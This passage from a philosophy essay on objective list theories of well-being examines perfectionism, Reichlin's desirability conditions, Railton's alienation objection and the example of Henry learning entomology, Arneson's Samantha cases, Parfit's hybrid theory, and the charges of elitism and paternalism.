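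Even knowledge and achievement, which perfectionists usually regard as their best examples, may not fit perfectionism. Von Kriegstein imagines two equally strong candidates who apply to the same university in successive years. One gets in, and the other is rejected only because the university gives an unusual number of places to rowers that year. Only the first has achieved something, yet both exercised their capacities equally well. Similarly, someone who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence can end up with a false belief instead of knowledge.

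Most people think that success adds something, though a perfectionist could deny this. George Sher argues that some capacities have built-in goals. Reasoning, for example, aims at truth, so we exercise it successfully only when we reach the truth. Von Kriegstein agrees that reasoning has this aim but doubts that a person who reaches the truth has always reasoned better than one who doesn't, since the difference may be luck.

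He believes these problems undermine the common argument that we should accept perfectionism because it explains a plausible list. Perfectionists can always adjust their account of human nature until it yields the right list, but then the match is no evidence for the theory. They need some independent reason to believe that developing human nature is good for us. Bradford calls the lack of a satisfying justification for this "the deep problem", and replies that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. Fletcher defends his list in much the same way. If both are right, perfectionists may leave fewer claims unexplained than list theorists do, but they must still leave at least one unexplained.

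William Lauinger prefers perfectionism for a different reason. He thinks anything that directly benefits you must be closely tied to your life. Suppose a friend defends you against people who are belittling you behind your back, but you never hear of it. According to Lauinger, a list theorist has to say you benefited, because this was an instance of friendship, even though it did not affect you. A perfectionist can deny that you benefited, because you were not exercising any capacity of your own.

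Reichlin replies that you did benefit, because if your friend had kept quiet, the friendship would have been less genuine and you would have been deceived about it. This is plausible when silence would have been disloyal. But if your friend had been elsewhere that day, the friendship would have been just as genuine. A list theorist could therefore say that you benefit from having a loyal friend, but need not benefit further from each loyal act. The friendship is closely tied to your life, since you are one of the two people in it.

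### Reichlin's five conditions

Reichlin thinks a list theorist can explain the goods without adopting perfectionism. He proposes that they are all desirable, meaning that people have reason to want them whether or not they do. Something is desirable, he says, if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome and enjoy it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
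- The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
- People who have not noticed how it benefits them can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they took it for granted.

Reichlin finds that six goods meet these conditions: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. He allows that experience may lead us to add others. Revenge fails because its satisfaction soon fades, and he doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list for the same reason. Requiring lasting satisfaction seems too strict, since an enjoyable afternoon may be good for someone even if it leaves none.

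The idea of desirability comes from Sidgwick, who used it to conclude that only pleasure is ultimately desirable. Reichlin's longer list therefore depends on his five conditions as well as the idea of desirability.

Health is a useful test because many people would call it only a means to other goods. Almost everyone wants to be healthy, and people who have taken their health for granted can learn to appreciate it. Health less clearly meets the condition about enjoyment. Reichlin says that being healthy brings no ordinary pleasure, and he quotes a physician's description of health as "life lived in the silence of the organs". His best evidence that it does meet the condition is that when we fall ill, we look back and realise how well off we were.

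But we would also miss health if it were only a means, because a sick person may miss being free of pain, going to work and seeing friends. A steady income seems to meet all five conditions too, since most people want one, remain glad to have it, can learn to appreciate it, and miss it badly when it stops. Yet money is a standard example of something good only for what it brings. The conditions do not reliably separate basic goods from very useful things, so they cannot show that health belongs on the list.

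The conditions also do not explain why health is good for us. Reichlin says that people's desires reveal that something is good but do not make it good, so meeting the conditions is only evidence that something is good. If he said instead that health is good *because* people want it and miss it, he would be moving towards the desire-fulfilment theory he rejects.

He suggests a deeper explanation, that desirability is grounded in basic features of human nature. On his view, for example, friendship is good for us because we are social animals, and knowledge because we are intelligent ones. He distinguishes this from traditional perfectionism, which he associates with a metaphysical theory of human nature, a single ideal life, and capacities that only humans have. But he still uses human nature to explain why friendship is good, so he also has to explain why a life that suits our nature is good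 for us.

### What intuition can show about a list

If neither human nature nor desirability settles what belongs on the list, we have to rely on intuition, meaning what seems true to us after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being argues that this does not put list theorists at a disadvantage, because hedonists and desire-fulfilment theorists also rely on intuition. Intuitions can be mistaken, and arguments can change them.

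Agreement between people's intuitions is some evidence that they are right. The lists overlap a good deal, although Reichlin exaggerates in saying that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on every one, since Fletcher leaves out knowledge. But even complete agreement would not explain why these things are good. Two people could be equally sure that friendship benefits us and disagree about whether this is because it fulfils our social nature.

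A hedonist can also try to explain the agreement away. People who constantly aim at pleasure tend to get less of it, while those who care about friends or games for their own sake tend to get more. So we might be better off believing that friendship is good in itself, even if only pleasure is. This explanation would weaken the evidence that the belief provides, though the belief could still be true.

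A similar objection applies to the hedonist's beliefs. Believing that pain is bad helps us survive whether or not the belief is true. A hedonist could answer that we do not need to rely on this belief, because anyone in pain can feel that the pain is bad. A list theorist who includes pleasure can say the same about pleasure and pain, but this is harder to say about knowledge, which may benefit people without their feeling anything.

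## Whether something can benefit a person who does not want it

If knowledge can benefit people without their feeling anything, it can presumably benefit people who have no interest in it. *Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) gives an example that makes this hard to believe. Henry reads a philosophy book that recommends a list of objective goods, including knowledge. He wants a good life, so he works through a textbook on entomology and learns a vast amount about insects. But he has no use for the knowledge, takes no pleasure in it, and will never care about it. Many people would say that Henry is no better off.

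Peter Railton stated the general complaint in 1986, when he argued that anything good in itself for a person must be connected with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. He called an account of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if the supposed good might not appeal to them at all. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo calls the intuition behind this view nearly universal.

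The complaint counts against objective lists because a list theorist who includes knowledge has to say that Henry benefited. Removing knowledge from the list does not answer the complaint if people can be just as indifferent to other items. As Heathwood points out, someone could move to a state with fewer laws, gain some freedom, and not care about it at all.

Railton asks what Henry would find attractive if Henry were rational and aware. List theorists can therefore reply that Henry's indifference proves little if he has overlooked what is interesting about insects. This reply fails if he has overlooked nothing, which is easy to imagine.

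### Two ways of depending on attitudes

Fletcher thinks the complaint runs together two claims about pro-attitudes, which are favourable attitudes of any kind, such as wanting, liking or endorsing:

1. Nothing is good for you unless you have a pro-attitude towards it.
2. Whether you have a given good depends on your pro-attitudes.

Hedonists might hope to use the first claim against list theorists, but hedonism is incompatible with it too. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears that it will corrupt his soul or anger his god. If he enjoys a meal in spite of himself, a hedonist has to say that the pleasure was good for him, even though he did not want it. (His guilt afterwards may do him more harm than the pleasure did him good, but the pleasure still counts for something.)

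A hedonist could reply that pleasure consists of a sensation and a desire for that sensation, so the ascetic must have wanted something. Fletcher agrees that on this account the ascetic wanted the taste of the food. But the ascetic did not want to be in the state of both tasting the food and wanting that taste, and the hedonist says this whole state was good for him.

The hedonist might then turn to the second claim and say that if the ascetic had not desired the taste, there would have been no pleasure to benefit him. A list theorist who includes friendship can also say that having this good depends on your attitudes, since you are no longer someone's friend if you stop caring about them.

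Fletcher concludes that hedonism is an objective list with one item. This is convincing if we compare pleasure with friendship, but less so if we compare it with knowledge. Henry's knowledge of insects does not depend on his having any favourable attitude. So a hedonist who accepts a desire-based account of pleasure can still say that pleasure always engages people in some way, but some goods on Finnis's list do not.

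### Goods that contain attitudes

Fletcher replies to Railton that all six goods on his own list contain pro-attitudes. Friendship involves affection, for instance, and achievement involves having aimed at what you achieved. Nobody could have these goods in abundance and be indifferent to everything in their life. He contrasts his list with one that contains only belonging to a certain kind of community, filling a certain social role or doing a certain kind of work, since people could have all of those things and loathe them.

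Fletcher thinks desire-fulfilment theorists are right that people whose lives are going well usually have many pro-attitudes, but wrong to infer that wanting something is enough to make it good for you. This inference is why they have trouble with cases like Parfit's stranger, whose recovery a sympathiser wants but never hears about. In Fletcher's view, attitudes are components of certain goods but do not make other things good for you.

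Reichlin objects that wanting your friend to be happy is not the same as wanting friendship. You might drift into a friendship you never wanted and then come to care about your friend. According to Reichlin, your concern for your friend is no evidence that the friendship is connected with your "deepest and most authentic desires".

This is correct, but it damages Fletcher's answer only if Railton's complaint requires that a person favour the good itself. Fanciullo argues that it does not. He imagines someone who spends a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and books but never values enjoyment. If a good must be something the person values, this life is no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall, which is very hard to accept. Some things are also good for babies and dogs, who cannot value anything in this sense.

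Fanciullo proposes a weaker requirement, that having the good must involve some positive feeling. He tests it on Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. Nothing about these parts of her life appeals to her, so it would be absurd to say that they are good for her in themselves. Friendships could still be good for someone who enjoys the company of friends but does not value friendship, because they do engage that person. Fanciullo thinks that the goods on Fletcher's list meet this requirement but that knowledge does not.

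Achievement may be an exception. Fanciullo doesn't count a mere disposition to act as engagement, and borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but finds nothing attractive about doing so. Fletcher, however, links achievement to engagement on the grounds that achievement involves an aim. Suppose Ann aims to finish a dull report by Friday and does so without any interest or satisfaction. She has succeeded in her aim but is no more engaged than the man with the radios. Fletcher could deny that this is a real achievement, or accept that one of his goods doesn't always engage the person who has it.

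Reichlin answers Railton differently. He says that the goods on his list meet his five conditions for desirability, so people who do not want them would probably come to want them after experiencing them. For instance, shy people who have never wanted close friends often find that friendship improves their lives once someone has persuaded them to try it. On this view, people may feel alienated from a good before they have it, but the feeling usually passes.

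Reichlin admits that this alienation will not pass for everyone, since his claim is about most reasonable people. He says that a good on the list is still a good even if a reasonable person never comes to accept it. Henry is such a person, because he has tried knowledge of insects and still does not care about it. A prediction about what most people would feel therefore does not reduce his alienation. Reichlin could say that Henry should try another branch of knowledge, but this would not show that Henry has benefited from entomology.

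### Samantha's poem and Samantha's love

Some list theorists reject the demand for engagement altogether. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes how Richard Arneson reached this view. In 1989 Arneson equated welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, but he later gave this up, partly because people living under oppression may learn to want very little. If the damage is permanent, they might go on wanting very little even when they are calm and fully informed. A theory based on their preferences would then imply that a meagre life is good for them.

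Arneson (1999) argued against the requirement that a person endorse a good for it to benefit her, using two cases about a woman called Samantha. In the first, she writes an excellent poem but denies that it adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". Arneson thinks the poem is still good for her. If the benefit depended on her endorsement, she could cancel it for a terrible reason or for no reason. He allows that she would be even better off if she did value the poem.

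This first case does not refute Railton, who asks only what people would find attractive if they were rational and aware. If she did not hold the silly theory, Samantha would presumably be pleased with her poem.

In the second case, Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return. But she has adopted a Stoic philosophy according to which emotional attachment makes a life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of satisfaction from other things, so she isn't unhappy. If she were, we might be judging only that a miserable life is a bad one. Arneson thinks it very implausible that the love has no value at all for her. He suspects that people who disagree are confusing the true claim that people usually get more out of things they value with the claim that they can get nothing out of things they don't value.

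Reichlin replies that the case is impossible, because Samantha cannot deeply love someone unless she somehow endorses the relationship. But people do sometimes love someone and sincerely wish that they did not. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his objection to Fletcher that caring about a friend does not show that you want the friendship. He could say that the objection was about what people want beforehand, whereas people who already love someone endorse the relationship. But Fletcher could then say the same about friendship, which would make Reichlin's objection much weaker.

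Samantha resembles the ascetic. Her love includes warm feelings towards another person, just as his pleasure includes wanting the taste of the food, and both reject the whole state on philosophical grounds. Anyone who thinks the meal benefited the ascetic therefore has a reason to think that love benefits Samantha. Neither case helps a list theorist show that knowledge benefits Henry, because his knowledge comes with no warm feelings.

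### Combining objective worth with desire

At the end of his appendix, Parfit sketches a theory on which Henry gains nothing from his knowledge, even though knowledge has objective worth. He begins with an argument that has persuaded some hedonists. They think knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty would not be good for someone who did not enjoy them and had "not the slightest desire that they continue", and conclude that all the value must lie in the enjoyment.

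Parfit replies that this argument assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is worth 10 to an astronomer to know how stars form and to delight in knowing it. The knowledge without the delight would be worth 1, and so would the same delight in a false theory. Removing the delight lowers the value by 9, so a hedonist might conclude that the delight was worth 9. But removing the knowledge also lowers the value by 9, so by the same reasoning the two parts would be worth 18 in a whole worth only 10. The hedonist's method therefore does not measure what each part is worth by itself. The parts are worth 2 in total, and the other 8 comes from having them together. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, identifies this as an application of G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities.

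Parfit's proposal, which philosophers now call a hybrid theory, is that what is good for someone is to have things such as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On this view, hedonists and list theorists each "saw only half of the truth", because each treated something necessary for well-being as sufficient.

Later writers have developed the idea in different ways, summarised in the PhilPapers guide to the literature. Robert Adams (1999) holds that well-being consists in enjoying what is excellent. Shelly Kagan (2009) examines what such a theory would have to settle, including what enjoyment is. Susan Wolf (1997) makes the narrower claim that meaningfulness, one aspect of a good life, consists in engaging in worthwhile projects.

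It matters whether the theory requires a person to enjoy something in order to benefit from it, or only to want it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being "confusedly euphoric". His thinking could have been good for him if wanting to think is enough, but it probably was not if he had to enjoy it.

The hybrid theory is attractive because it can deny that a man who strongly wants to count blades of grass benefits from doing so, since counting grass has no objective worth. But the same reasoning applies to innocent pleasures. Parfit says that pleasure in many kinds of object has no value. If popping bubble wrap has no objective worth, someone who spends a happy ten minutes doing it gains nothing. A hybrid theorist could reply that harmless relaxation is worth having, but then it is harder to explain why the grass-counter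 cannot claim the same. Defenders of the theory also have to say what belongs on the list of worthy objects and why.

We could soften the theory by giving each part a small value of its own, as in the astronomer example. The bubble wrap would then do a little good, but so would Henry's knowledge, and Railton's complaint would apply again on a smaller scale. If we give the parts no value of their own, we avoid the complaint but have to say that Samantha gains nothing from her love. Steven Wall and David Sobel (2020) favour a hybrid theory in which a person's attitudes matter but are not a strict condition on every benefit.

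Heathwood doubts that hybrid theories fully satisfy the intuition behind Railton's complaint. One reason is that people might care only about things that have no objective worth. On a hybrid theory, nothing would then be good for them until they came to care about something else. This is compatible with Railton's words, since he does not say that everything that engages us is good for us, but such people might still feel that the theory takes little account of them.

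### Elitism and paternalism

List theorists who think that love benefits Samantha even if she does not want it claim to know better than she does what is good for her. Critics call this elitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being replies that a theory could be both elitist and true. A doctor may also know better than a patient what is making the patient ill, and that does not make the diagnosis wrong.

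A more practical worry is that list theorists will force people to accept things that are supposedly good for them. This worry depends on a further moral premise because, as Fletcher points out, something can be good for you without other people being allowed to force it on you. The encyclopedia entry adds that someone could hold a highly elitist view of well-being and still oppose all paternalism (interference with people's choices for their own good). Desire-fulfilment theorists face the same question. Hiding a friend's cigarettes might fulfil more of her desires over her whole life, but this does not settle whether you may hide them.

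Accepting a list can still weaken one argument against paternalism. Those who think well-being depends on people's own preferences can say that overriding what people want usually harms them. A list theorist cannot rely on this so heavily. Arneson defends interference even with some fully voluntary choices. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, he appeals not only to his list but also to a moral duty to make good use of one's life, and to the special importance of helping people who are badly off, who tend to be worse at making choices.

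List theorists can also include autonomy on the list, as Griffin did. Forcing someone to do something then harms that person's well-being in one respect, and the harm may be greater than the benefit. Arneson gives this as one reason for restraint. A large enough gain in health or knowledge could still outweigh a small loss of autonomy. Anyone who wants to rule out paternalism entirely needs to appeal to a moral right against it, whatever their theory of well-being.

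*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* argues that Arneson cannot consistently appeal to autonomy. He defines it as pursuing goals adopted after reflection, which seems to bring back the attitudes he excluded. But Fletcher's distinction between the two kinds of dependence suggests a reply. Attitudes are part of autonomy, as they are part of friendship, but it does not follow that knowledge or love can benefit a person only if they endorse it.

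The paper proposes instead that a listed good benefits you unless you would reject it after careful reflection, free from ignorance and distorted thinking. You need not actively want it. This test is supposed to consider only how people reach their judgement, not whether their reasons are correct. Yet the paper treats the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love as irrational because it rests on a mistaken philosophical belief. If she has reflected carefully and knows what love is like, her rejection seems to fail the test only if we judge her reasons.

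### What each theory implies about Henry

A list theorist who counts knowledge as a good, as Finnis does, has to say that learning about insects made Henry's life go at least slightly better. It might have done him more good if he had enjoyed it, but his indifference does not remove the benefit.

Fletcher's list includes achievement but not knowledge, and he counts reaching an intellectual goal as an achievement. Henry set out to learn about insects and succeeded, so on this view he benefited, unless an achievement has to mean something to the person afterwards.

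On a strict hybrid theory, Henry does not benefit. His knowledge has objective worth, but he neither enjoys it nor wants it for its own sake.

A desire-fulfilment theorist can reach the same verdict more simply, by counting only what people want for its own sake. Henry wanted the knowledge only as a means to a good life, so it does not count, even if he would have wanted it for its own sake had he been better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that a desire theory must require actual desires, because otherwise there is no desire to fulfil.

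The theories also differ about when Henry's knowledge would benefit him if, contrary to Heathwood's description, he became fascinated by beetles ten years later. A hybrid theorist would say that it began to benefit him then, and a desire-fulfilment theorist could agree. Finnis would say that it had been good for him all along, and Reichlin would say that Henry had finally noticed it was good for him.
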